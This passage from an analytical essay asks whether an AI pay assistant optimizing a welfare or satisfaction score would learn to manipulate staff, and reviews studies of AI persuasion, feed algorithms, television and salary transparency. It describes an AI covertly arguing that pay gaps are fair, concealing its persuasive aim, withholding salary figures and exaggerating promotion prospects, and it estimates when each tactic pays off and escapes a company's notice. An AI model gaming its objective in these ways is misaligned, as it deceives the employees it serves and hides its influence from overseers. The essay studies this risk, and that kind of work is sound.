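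If chatbots persuade mostly by supplying facts, they may have less power over fairness attitudes than over policy views. An assistant can still tell an employee who knows everyone's salary why the salaries differ, but it has fewer new facts to offer. However, Chen and colleagues found that using information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so, and did not find that it worked better overall. The best approach therefore seems to depend on the model.

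There is some evidence that chatbots weaken convictions more easily than they strengthen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to weaken or strengthen people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. People became less confident for up to 21 days when the AI tried to weaken their views, but did not become more confident when it tried to strengthen them. If the same is true of attitudes to fairness, an AI could reduce people's aversion to inequality more easily than it could increase it. But people can become less sure that a gap is unjust without disliking it any less.

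### Persuasion as a target

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested a system that optimizes for changing opinions. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The persuasive effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, the same as that of a version of the much larger GPT-4o.

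This is direct evidence that a system can learn to change real people's opinions when rewarded for doing so. The researchers set opinion change as the target, whereas a welfare-maximizing AI would have to discover that changing people's attitudes raises its score. It could then use the same method. A company could collect the necessary data just by surveying staff after each conversation.

The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a strict rule against false claims might reduce an assistant's influence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. An assistant might still gain by choosing whom to persuade, since lowering the highest earner's beta raises the score most, but studying that person's background first would help little.

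AI also seems better at this than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

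The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A company could always have hired someone to persuade its staff to complain less about pay, but an AI can do it better and can talk to all the staff at once.

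In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. These people gave up real money for others who had less, which is what a high beta would lead them to do. But the AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so it may have changed their beliefs about charity without changing their dislike of inequality.

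Ordinary advice seems to have far less effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how they divided the prize. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models that argued for one side had a clear effect on political opinions, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect.

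This contrast makes the choice of objective more important. A pay assistant that only answers questions may leave people's attitudes roughly unchanged, but the same assistant could strongly influence them if its objective rewarded persuasion.

A company also can't rely on what people say to predict what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that most changed people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment (0.05) and weak in the second (0.18). Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change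 opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign.

The weights alpha and beta describe what people would give up for a fairer outcome. A chatbot could therefore persuade staff that pay gaps are acceptable without changing either weight, or make them less willing to pay for equality without changing their answers to an opinion survey.

### How long persuasion lasts

The effects of persuasion fade in practice, unlike in the example of the two colleagues who earn 30 and 70, where persuasion produced a net gain within three months because the new attitudes never faded. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited between five and ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original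 size. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These figures can replace the assumption that the change is permanent. Suppose that 40% of the effect remains one month after persuasion and 15% remains after ten months, with a steady decline in between. An assistant that halves the colleagues' weights then gains 6.4 points in the second month, instead of the 16 it would gain without fading. It recovers the 20 points lost through persuasion after five months instead of three, so fading on this scale delays the net gain but does not remove the incentive.

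The calculation uses rates of fading measured for policy views, and changes in fairness attitudes could fade faster or more slowly. It also assumes that the assistant persuades people only once, as a chatbot does in a survey experiment with a single conversation. A workplace assistant can return to the subject whenever someone asks about pay.

### Covert and open argument

Nearly all of these experiments put people in a conversation designed solely to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive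 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to talk about politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the striking results from studies have not carried over to the real world.

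This is reassuring about general-purpose chatbots, but less so about an assistant whose job is to discuss pay. Staff raise the topic themselves, and some will ask outright whether a gap is fair. The assistant can then have the kind of conversation that worked without forcing anyone into it.

Covert influence can also be strong when people have no settled view to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by a chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Choosing a book matters much less than giving up a conviction about fairness, but a new employee who has never thought about the company's pay scale may be more like someone choosing a book than like a voter with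 settled views.

A welfare-maximizing AI could prefer the less effective method of changing attitudes if it takes up less working time. Suppose an open conversation lowers the sum of the two colleagues' weights from 0.8 to 0.72, which adds 3.2 points a month at first. If the conversation takes up working time worth 20 points and its effect fades at the rates above, the gains do not make up for the lost time within ten months. Covert argument with about a tenth of the effect adds only 0.3 points a month, but it takes almost no extra time because the assistant can work it into answers that staff wanted anyway.

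The difference between the effects of the open conversation and the covert chatbot may also shrink with time. If only 14% of the open conversation's effect remains after several months, it falls from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.05, which is not much more than the covert chatbot's effect over eight weeks. Covert argument can continue indefinitely, but eight weeks is too short to tell whether its effect would keep growing.

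A small effect is also harder for the AI to learn. If the company retrains its assistant on staff surveys, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations will usually be too small to distinguish from noise, whereas arguing openly in conversation clearly improves the score. An AI that learns by trial and error would therefore probably discover open argument first. The company would notice this method more easily, provided somebody reads the conversations.

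A chatbot can argue openly and still hide its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued openly but had instructions not to reveal that it aimed to persuade. It moved opinion by 12.6 points, but by 6.3 points when the researchers disclosed those instructions. A label that only identified it as an AI made no difference. A pay assistant may therefore earn the most reward by arguing openly that pay gaps are reasonable without disclosing why it is arguing.

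### A trial that measures alpha and beta

A fairly simple experiment is still missing. Researchers would measure people's alpha and beta, randomly assign each person to one of three chatbots, and measure the two weights again after the conversation. One chatbot would argue that comparing salaries is petty, another that large gaps are unjust, and the third would talk about something unrelated. The unrelated conversation would provide the comparison that the experiment with the Teacher lacked. Testing arguments in both directions would show whether an attitude to inequality is easier to weaken than to strengthen.

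The measurement could use choices between sums of money, with both people's payoffs on the screen. Suppose a participant can take 30 while another person gets 70, or choose an equal split that gives each less than 30. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, someone with an alpha of 0.47 would accept an equal split as low as 11.2 each. If a chatbot halved their alpha, they would accept no less than 20.6. These amounts equal the poorer colleague's utility before and after persuasion, because an equal split has no gap to subtract. The trial would therefore measure the change in the welfare score directly, in units of money.

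The same method works for beta. A participant with a beta of 0.33 who could have 70 while the other person gets 30 would instead accept an equal split of 56.8 each, but would want 63.4 each if their beta halved. Real payments would matter because opinions and actions were only weakly related in the petition experiments.

To find out what kind of change occurred, the researchers could also ask participants to estimate real pay gaps and say whether they support a minimum salary. Each kind of change should produce a different pattern of answers.

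| What the chatbot changed | Choices between known payoffs | Estimates of real pay gaps | Support for a minimum salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people mind a gap | Change | Stay the same | May change |
| How large they think the gap is | Stay the same | Change | May change |
| What they think a minimum salary would do | Stay the same | Stay the same | Changes |

The minimum-wage experiments measured only the kind of outcome in the last column, which can change in all three cases.

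The number of participants needed would depend on the kind of persuasion tested. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 120 people in each. A covert trial, looking for a shift of 0.034, needs about 13,600 in each. Measuring the same people twice would reduce both numbers, but the covert trial would still need more than a hundred times as many participants. A company with 200 employees could not detect an effect that small by surveying its own staff.

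The result would also help predict what an optimizer would do. When half of every transfer is lost in the four-player coin game proposed earlier, the AI scores higher by persuading the players than by equalizing their coins only if its messages can lower the sum of each player's weights from 0.8 to below about 0.43. If the trial found that even an open conversation lowers the sum by no more than a tenth, an AI in that game would score higher by redistributing the coins.

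## Field and natural experiments: feeds, television and public income records

A pay assistant could influence staff without arguing with them, by selecting and ordering what they see (content curation). It might fill the company's news page with stories of colleagues who worked their way up, or stop showing salary tables. Social media companies curate content for billions of people, television producers have done so for decades, and governments do something similar when they decide whether to publish people's incomes. Researchers have studied the effects of all three outside the laboratory. None measured alpha or beta, but some asked questions about inequality that come close.

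### Turning a feed algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. Without X's help, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 active US users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

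About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithm before the experiment and the rest had not, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching it on and of switching it off.

| Share of participants who | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
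| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on produced a statistically significant change in every row, and switching it off produced none. The increase of 4.7 percentage points in the top row concerns issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, they found that people who switched the algorithm on moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That is more than three times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies asked about different issues.

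Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said these effects are small by the usual conventions but emerged after just seven weeks (Dolan, 2026, *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*). Widmer also warned against assuming that other platforms or periods would show the same effects.

None of the political outcomes that Gauthier and colleagues describe concerns redistribution or inequality. The closest is how people rank their priorities, but someone who comes to worry more about inflation may mind a pay gap as much as before. The algorithm also had no significant effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a press release, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than deeper political identities. It is unclear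 whether inequity aversion is more like an opinion on a current issue or an identity such as party loyalty. If it is more like party loyalty, seven weeks of a slanted feed might not change it.

To find out why switching the algorithm off had no effect, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. News organizations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22% and 27% respectively. Conservative posts were more common in the algorithmic feed (17% compared with 15%), and its average post had nearly five times as many likes.

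People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched. People who had already been using the algorithm kept following the accounts they had found through it after they turned it off, so they had little reason to change their views back. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. Users have to actively choose the chronological feed, so those who had chosen it may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not observe.

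This matters for auditing a pay assistant. A company might switch the assistant off in half its offices and find, two months later, that attitudes to pay are the same everywhere. That could mean that the assistant never influenced anyone, or that staff kept the comparisons and habits of mind they picked up from it. Measuring attitudes before and after an office *starts* using the assistant would be more informative.

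It also weakens the most reassuring evidence about feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Serlin and Yorgason (2026), in *Buying Followers*, list other Facebook experiments that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. These also tended to leave people's views on issues unchanged.

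All of these experiments took something away from people who were already using the platforms, so they can't rule out an effect of first exposure. Their results are equally consistent with the simpler view that Meta's algorithms have little influence on political attitudes. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.

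### A new owner for Twitter

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company reinstated banned accounts and changed its recommendation algorithm, and conservatives became more active on the site. Serlin and Yorgason used a long-running survey to compare people who had visited Twitter daily in 2021 with other respondents, before and after the purchase. They had data on 8,362 people and 145 questions about social and political issues.

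After the purchase, the daily users' answers moved to the right by 0.036 standard deviations relative to other people's, about a third of the difference between men and women before the purchase. The change was still visible up to two years later, far longer than most experiments last.

The study did not randomly assign people to use Twitter, so the result depends on the assumption that daily users and others would otherwise have changed in the same way. Serlin and Yorgason support this assumption with several checks. They found that daily users had not been moving to the right beforehand, and that similar people who did not use Twitter daily showed no such shift afterwards.

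Unlike the experiment on X, this study included questions about inequality. Among the questions on economic policy, the largest shifts were in views of whether the economy and the tax system are fair. Daily users became more likely to say that it is good for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more. After adjustment for personal characteristics, this shift was 0.176 standard deviations (standard error 0.071). Without the adjustment, it was less than half as large and could easily be due to chance. Serlin and Yorgason also picked this result as one of 20 out of 145 for being large and precise, so it probably overstates the true effect.

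The questions about economic fairness mix attitudes with beliefs. One asks how much it bothers people that some of the wealthy don't pay their fair share, which is close to asking how much they mind an inequality. Another asks whether most people can get ahead if they work hard, which is a belief about how the economy works. Since Serlin and Yorgason report only a combined effect for these questions, we cannot tell whether people became less bothered by inequality or more convinced that the rich had earned their money.

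The shift occurred only among people who kept using the site daily, whose answers moved by 0.064 standard deviations. The most liberal users were the most likely to stop using it. This resembles the simulated news recommender whose audience narrowed to a single type of user. A platform that surveyed only its current users would overestimate how much it had changed people's minds, because some of the apparent change would come from people leaving.

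### Rags-to-riches television

Many Americans still believe that anyone who works hard can get ahead, although the share of children who grow up to earn more than their parents has fallen by more than 40%. In *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility*, Kim attributes part of this belief to television shows such as *America's Got Talent* and *Shark Tank*, in which ordinary people work hard and win money, a contract or a career. About 71% of the competitive reality and game shows that aired in the United States between 2015 and 2017 fit this pattern.

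Kim tested the effect of such shows on 763 people online and 203 visitors to markets and festivals, many of whom watched in a converted truck. Each person saw a clip of less than five minutes, in which either a contestant overcame hardship and succeeded or a trainer calmed an aggressive dog. On a 100-point scale of belief in upward mobility, people who saw a contestant succeed scored 5.5 points higher online and 6.8 points higher at the markets and festivals. Online, the effect was 15 points among Republicans and about 1 point among Democrats.

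Kim also surveyed 3,004 Americans about the shows they regularly watched. After adjusting for other viewing, personal circumstances and the local economy, Kim found that people who watched six or more rags-to-riches shows scored 4 points higher on belief in mobility than people who watched none. The shows may not have caused the difference, since people who already believe in hard work may enjoy them more. The difference is smaller than the effect of a single clip, which may mean that much of a clip's effect wears off, though the samples differed.

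All these results concern mobility, and a person can believe in mobility and still dislike inequality. Kim tested the link between the two in a smaller experiment with 119 people at a Pennsylvania market in the spring of 2019. Some watched a contestant succeed through talent or hard work. Others watched a couple win half a million dollars mostly by luck. Kim cut the couple's background and their correct quiz answers from the clip so that nothing would suggest they deserved the money.

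| Outcome | Effect of seeing success through merit instead of luck | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of inequality (100-point scale) | +9.8 points | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Opposition to redistribution (100-point scale) | +7.9 points | Only at the 10% level |
| Says rich people worked harder | +17.5 percentage points | Only at the 10% level |
| Says poor people lack effort | −9.0 percentage points | No |

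This is the closest known case of entertainment making inequality seem more acceptable. Because the study had so few participants, the true effect on tolerance could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points. The design also can't show whether the stories of merit made people more tolerant or the undeserved jackpot made them less so. Kim describes the finding as not conclusive. Columbia News' *Proposing a False Narrative of the American Dream* less cautiously presents Kim's later book, *The American Mirage*, as showing that such programmes foster tolerance of inequality and weaken support for redistribution.

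It is also unclear whether anyone's inequity aversion fell. Kim's tolerance scale averages answers about whether the income gap is a serious problem, whether inequality is desirable because people contribute different amounts, and whether high earners deserve their pay. A clip about a hard-working inventor could persuade viewers that high earners deserve their pay without making them any less opposed to gaps they consider undeserved.

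This distinction may matter less for a welfare score than it seems. If the company in the workplace example asks staff how much the actual pay gaps bother them, their answers will depend partly on whether they think their colleagues deserve their salaries. Stories about hard work could then lower the alpha the company measures, even if the staff's principles haven't changed.

An assistant could do this without saying anything false. The contestants on these shows are real people, and so are the few employees who rose from the post room to management. The stories mislead because people hear them more often than such things happen. Fact-checkers would find no errors in the individual statements, so to detect the problem the company would have to ask staff how common they think promotion is and compare their answers with its records.

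### Making salaries and tax records public

Feeds and television shows can change how people interpret inequality. Publishing incomes changes which income gaps people know about, without initially changing anyone's income.

In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, put the salaries of all state employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) e-mailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the website. A few days later, they surveyed all staff on those campuses about their pay and jobs. The e-mail raised the share of staff who had used the website from 20% to nearly 50%, and four fifths of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

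The e-mail made staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job less satisfied with their pay and their job, and more likely to say they would look for another job. The effect was concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter. The e-mail did not change satisfaction among staff above the median. A person's rank among colleagues mattered more than the size of the pay gap, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt function counts only the size.

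These comparisons understate the effect of seeing the salaries, because the e-mail led only about 30% of recipients to visit a website they would not otherwise have used. In Card and colleagues' model, the effect on a person who looks is more than three times the average difference between people who received the e-mail and people who did not. The results may be biased, since only about a fifth of staff answered the survey. To check whether merely mentioning pay inequality caused the effects, the researchers sent some staff a similar e-mail about a website that listed only top administrators' pay.

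Learning their colleagues' salaries made lower-paid employees less satisfied, as one would expect if people dislike being behind. If they had seen high salaries around them mainly as a sign of what they might earn later, the information should have pleased them. A positive beta would also predict some loss of satisfaction among the higher-paid, but Card and colleagues found none.

Suppose the two colleagues who earn 30 and 70 don't know each other's salaries. Card and colleagues assume in their model that people in this position expect others to earn about as much as they do themselves. Neither colleague would then perceive a gap. If the score counts only the gaps people perceive, it is 100, the same as if each earned 50. When they find out, it falls to 68. Keeping the salaries hidden therefore adds 32 points, twice as much as halving everyone's alpha and beta. If the richer colleague doesn't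 mind being ahead, as the Californian results suggest, secrecy still adds 18.8 points, all from the poorer colleague, who still earns 30.

Employers had a reason to keep salaries secret before they had AI assistants. Card and colleagues note that about a third of US companies forbid staff to discuss their pay, and conclude that secrecy benefits employers because disclosure upsets the lower-paid more than it pleases the higher-paid. But secrecy may harm the lower-paid, because people who don't know they are underpaid have less reason to ask for a raise or look for another job. In California, some of those who found out intended to look for another job.

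Norway's tax records became easily accessible online in 2001, so anyone could look up the income of a neighbour or colleague. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, estimated that this increased the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

These figures are consistent with either a rise or a fall in average well-being. The happiness gap between richer and poorer people could grow from 1 point to 1.29 on some scale because only the poorer became less happy, or because only the richer became happier. In the first case the average fell, and an AI that maximized it would gain by hiding incomes. In the second the average rose, and the AI would gain by publishing them. The Californian results suggest that hiding incomes would raise the average, but they come from one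 employer and cover only the first few days.

In an earlier draft, Perez-Truglia also reported that the online records corrected people's misperceptions of the income distribution and changed their preferences for redistribution. This is weak evidence, because the draft's abstract doesn't give the direction of the change and the published article's abstract doesn't mention redistribution. If the result is right, an AI that hid income gaps to raise satisfaction could also change support for policies that would narrow them.

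### Who or what chose the content

In most of these cases, no optimizer chose what people saw.

| Case | Chosen by an algorithm | Chosen by people | Settled by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed on X | Which posts to show, and in what order | The owner set the platform's policies, users chose whom to follow, and researchers assigned the feeds | Nothing that the study examined |
| Feeds on Facebook and Instagram | Which posts to show to users who kept the algorithm | Academics and Meta arranged the chronological feeds | Nothing that the studies examined |
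| Rags-to-riches television | Nothing | Producers chose the stories, and Kim chose the clips for the experiments | Nothing that the study examined |
| Salaries in California | Nothing | A newspaper built the website, and researchers chose who received the e-mail | Salaries were public information |
| Tax records in Norway | Nothing | People chose whose income to look up | Tax records were public information |

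Even where the law made incomes public, someone had to decide how easy they would be to find. In California, people had to request a salary in writing until the newspaper built its website. Sweden, Finland and Iceland also had public tax records, and Perez-Truglia recounts in a short article that they had to decide whether to make them as easy to find online as Norway did. Supporters hoped to deter corrupt politicians and tax evaders, while opponents feared that people would snoop on their friends. An AI assistant that answers questions about pay would make the same kind of decision many times a day, whenever it chose between naming a figure and linking to a long document that contains it.

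Only the feeds involved an optimizer, and nobody has shown that it was optimizing for changes in attitudes. The posts that X's algorithm favoured had far more likes, comments and reposts, as one would expect if it was optimized for engagement. Its political slant could be a side effect of that. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content, years before Musk bought the company. They also say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, and their data cannot separate the influence of those preferences from that of optimizing for engagement.

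An AI scored by life satisfaction would have had no reason to repeat what the feed did in the X experiment, which changed people's political opinions but did not detectably change their well-being. In California, by contrast, a single e-mail about colleagues' salaries made the lower-paid less satisfied within days. An assistant that sometimes gave salary figures and sometimes left them out could learn from the difference in satisfaction to leave them out, without representing anyone's sense of fairness. One company's survey might be too small to reveal the pattern, but a supplier that trained one assistant on answers from hundreds of companies could have enough data.

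## Surveys: whether people who accept inequality report higher well-being

In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, people who mind inequality less are better off by definition. If a company scored its assistant by staff satisfaction surveys instead, the assistant's incentive to reduce inequity aversion would depend on whether people who mind inequality less also report being more satisfied. Someone can object strongly to a pay gap and still rate their life eight out of ten. If most people are like that, the assistant has little to gain from changing anyone's attitude to fairness.

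Psychologists have mostly studied this question through system justification, the tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate. According to system justification theory, this tendency comforts people, because those who think their society is fair have less reason to feel anxious or guilty about it.

### Ideology and happiness

Conservatives tend to report being happier than liberals. In *Why are Conservatives Happier than Liberals?*, Napier and Jost (2008) proposed that this is partly because conservatives find inequality easier to accept. They tested the idea in three studies, using nationally representative surveys from the United States and nine other countries.

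Napier and Jost used a sample of 1,142 American voters interviewed around the 2000 presidential election. They measured "rationalization of inequality" by how far people agreed with six statements, for example that it isn't really a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others. In another sample, from 1995, 1,176 Americans rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 and their happiness from 1 to 4. People on the right reported higher well-being, but the difference was smaller between conservatives and liberals who accepted inequality to the same degree.

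The six statements measure attitudes to fairness more directly than most survey questions do, since agreeing that unequal chances are no great problem is much the same as not minding them. But the measure is rough, with a reliability of 0.66 on a scale where 1 would mean that people's answers to all six were perfectly consistent.

In the third study, which used American surveys from 1974 to 2004, the happiness gap between liberals and conservatives widened as the Gini index rose. According to Good Authority's *Why is this man glowering when he should be smiling*, only liberals' well-being fell as inequality rose. This fits the welfare formula, in which a low weight on inequality raises welfare more when inequality is higher. But much else changed in the United States over those thirty years.

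### How strong the link is, and whether it holds for the poor

In the largest test so far, people who supported the status quo reported only slightly higher well-being. *Supporting the status quo is weakly associated with subjective well-being* (Vargas Salfate, Spielmann and Briley, 2024) combined 1,627 studies with a total of 1,856,940 participants and found a correlation of 0.07. This means that differences in support for the status quo account for about half of 1% of the variation in well-being. An earlier meta-analysis of 97 samples, *The relationship between right-wing ideological attitudes and psychological well-being* (Onraet, Van Hiel and Dhont, 2013), also found a weak positive link between right-wing attitudes and well-being.

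For comparison, Tan, Kraus and colleagues combined 357 studies of social standing and well-being, with more than 2.3 million participants. The correlation with well-being was 0.23 for income and 0.22 for where people thought they stood in society. Income thus predicts satisfaction about three times as well as support for the status quo does.

According to Vargas Salfate and colleagues, under the theory, accepting the system should make high-status people feel better and low-status people feel worse. They found no evidence of this difference. Among both rich and poor people, those who accept the status quo seem to be slightly more satisfied than those who don't. An assistant scored by satisfaction would therefore have no reason to avoid persuading the lowest earners to accept inequality.

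The average covers many different beliefs, and those about a person's own situation may matter more. *Inequality or Dignity* (Bahamondes, 2026) tests whether such beliefs soften the effect of discrimination on marginalized groups in Chile, particularly when they concern the injustice most salient to the person. If they do, employees' beliefs about their company's pay scale would affect them more than their beliefs about society.

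### Following the same people over time

A correlation of 0.07 could arise without acceptance making anyone happier. People who are doing well may conclude that the system works, or a cheerful temperament may make people both more satisfied and less critical of the system. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by surveying the same people repeatedly.

The results conflict. *System justification enhances well-being* (Vargas-Salfate, 2018) used a longitudinal survey of 5,901 people in 18 countries and found that those who saw the system as fair were more satisfied with life, and less anxious and depressed. *A Longitudinal Test of the Conservative-Liberal Well-Being Gap* (2023) found that conservatism did not predict later well-being among 8,740 people in 19 countries, or among 2,554 people in Chile. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that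 the international data came from only two surveys six months apart. In some analyses of the Chilean data, people with higher life satisfaction later became more conservative, which is the reverse of what we would expect if conservative beliefs comforted people.

A smaller study shows how much the method matters. For the doctoral thesis *Across borders and time*, Valdes (2025) surveyed 339 New Zealanders monthly from September to December 2023, with 265 remaining by the final survey. Participants used seven-point scales to rate four statements, such as "In general, I find New Zealand society to be fair", and their satisfaction with their life and standard of living.

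Each month, the correlation between the two ratings was between 0.31 and 0.39, far above the average in the meta-analysis. Valdes notes that inconsistent measures of system justification may partly explain why that average is weak. An ordinary longitudinal model also suggested a small effect over time. For each additional point of system justification, people were 0.06 points more satisfied a month later, after adjusting for their earlier satisfaction.

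That model can confuse lasting differences between people with changes within a person. Valdes therefore ran a second model, which compared each person with their own usual level. In this model, people who saw society as fairer than usual one month were not more satisfied the next. The only significant link from one rating to the other ran from satisfaction to fairness, and people who were more satisfied than usual saw society as slightly *less* fair a month later. People who generally saw society as fairer were still generally more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46. Valdes concludes that the comforting effect disappears under the more robust method.

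The second comparison is the relevant one because an assistant has to change the people the company already employs. It doesn't support the idea that persuading employees that pay is fair would make them more satisfied. But the study had so few people, and only three months between its first and last surveys, that it could easily have missed a small or slow effect.

### Inequality and happiness in Europe and the United States

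The welfare formula also predicts that people are less happy where inequality is higher, and that this effect is smaller for people who mind inequality less. *Inequality and Happiness* (Alesina, Di Tella and MacCulloch, 2004) tested the first prediction with 123,668 survey answers from 12 European countries between 1975 and 1992 and from American states between 1981 and 1996. It controlled for people's income and other personal characteristics, lasting differences between places, and changes common to all places in a given year.

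In Europe, a 10-point rise in the Gini index (on a scale from 0 to 100) lowered the share of people who were very satisfied with their lives by 5.5 percentage points, from 26.5% to 21.0%. In the United States, the same rise lowered the share who were very happy by 5.8 points, from 31.3%. The American estimate shrank by about a quarter when Alesina and colleagues controlled for unemployment, and it was not statistically significant with other inequality data. The difference between Europe and the United States could easily be due to chance, so Alesina and colleagues describe the European effect in the published abstract only as more precisely defined.

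The contrast between groups is clearer. The results in the table adjust for unemployment, and the two figures show how the share of very satisfied people changes when the Gini index rises by 4.3 points, which is one standard deviation in the European data.

| Group | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | −3.7 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Richer half | No significant effect | Less happy |
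| Left-wing | −3.8 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Right-wing | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Alesina and colleagues doubt that Europeans just have a stronger taste for equality. If people wanted more equality as they got richer, rich Europeans should mind inequality more than poor ones, and they don't. Alesina and colleagues prefer to explain the difference by perceived mobility. In the World Values Survey, 71% of Americans believed that the poor have a chance of escaping poverty, compared with 40% of Europeans. Poor Americans may therefore expect to move up, while rich Americans worry about falling.

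If this is right, a belief about the future can remove the unhappiness that inequality causes without changing anyone's alpha or beta. An assistant scored on satisfaction could do this by exaggerating people's chances of promotion, much as rags-to-riches television strengthens viewers' belief in upward mobility.

The relationship may also depend on culture. *Culture Moderates the Relation Between Income Inequality and Subjective Well-Being* reports four studies in which higher inequality went with higher well-being in conservative countries. In liberal countries, higher inequality mostly went with lower well-being, but not significantly. In two of the studies, a country's culture made more difference to people of lower status, and satisfaction with their finances explained some or all of this. So a poor person's reported satisfaction is a particularly unreliable guide to whether inequality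 is harming them.

### Ideas of a fair gap change without any AI

In *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences* (2017), the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump found in three experiments that people who experience larger income gaps, or learn that gaps in their country are large, come to regard larger gaps as legitimate. A fourth experiment indicated that this happens partly because people want to see the existing system as fair. In a supplementary analysis, both Democrats and Republicans raised their idea of a fair gap after learning about inequality, Republicans perhaps twice as much.

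Suppose the two colleagues who earn 30 and 70 mind only the part of the gap that exceeds what they think fair, and that they gradually come to see half of the actual gap as fair. With alpha and beta adding up to 0.8, the gap of 40 then lowers the welfare score by 0.8 × (40 − 20) = 16 points.

| New pay gap | Loss at first | Loss after people adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 40 (no change) | 16 | 16 |
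| 60 | 32 | 24 |

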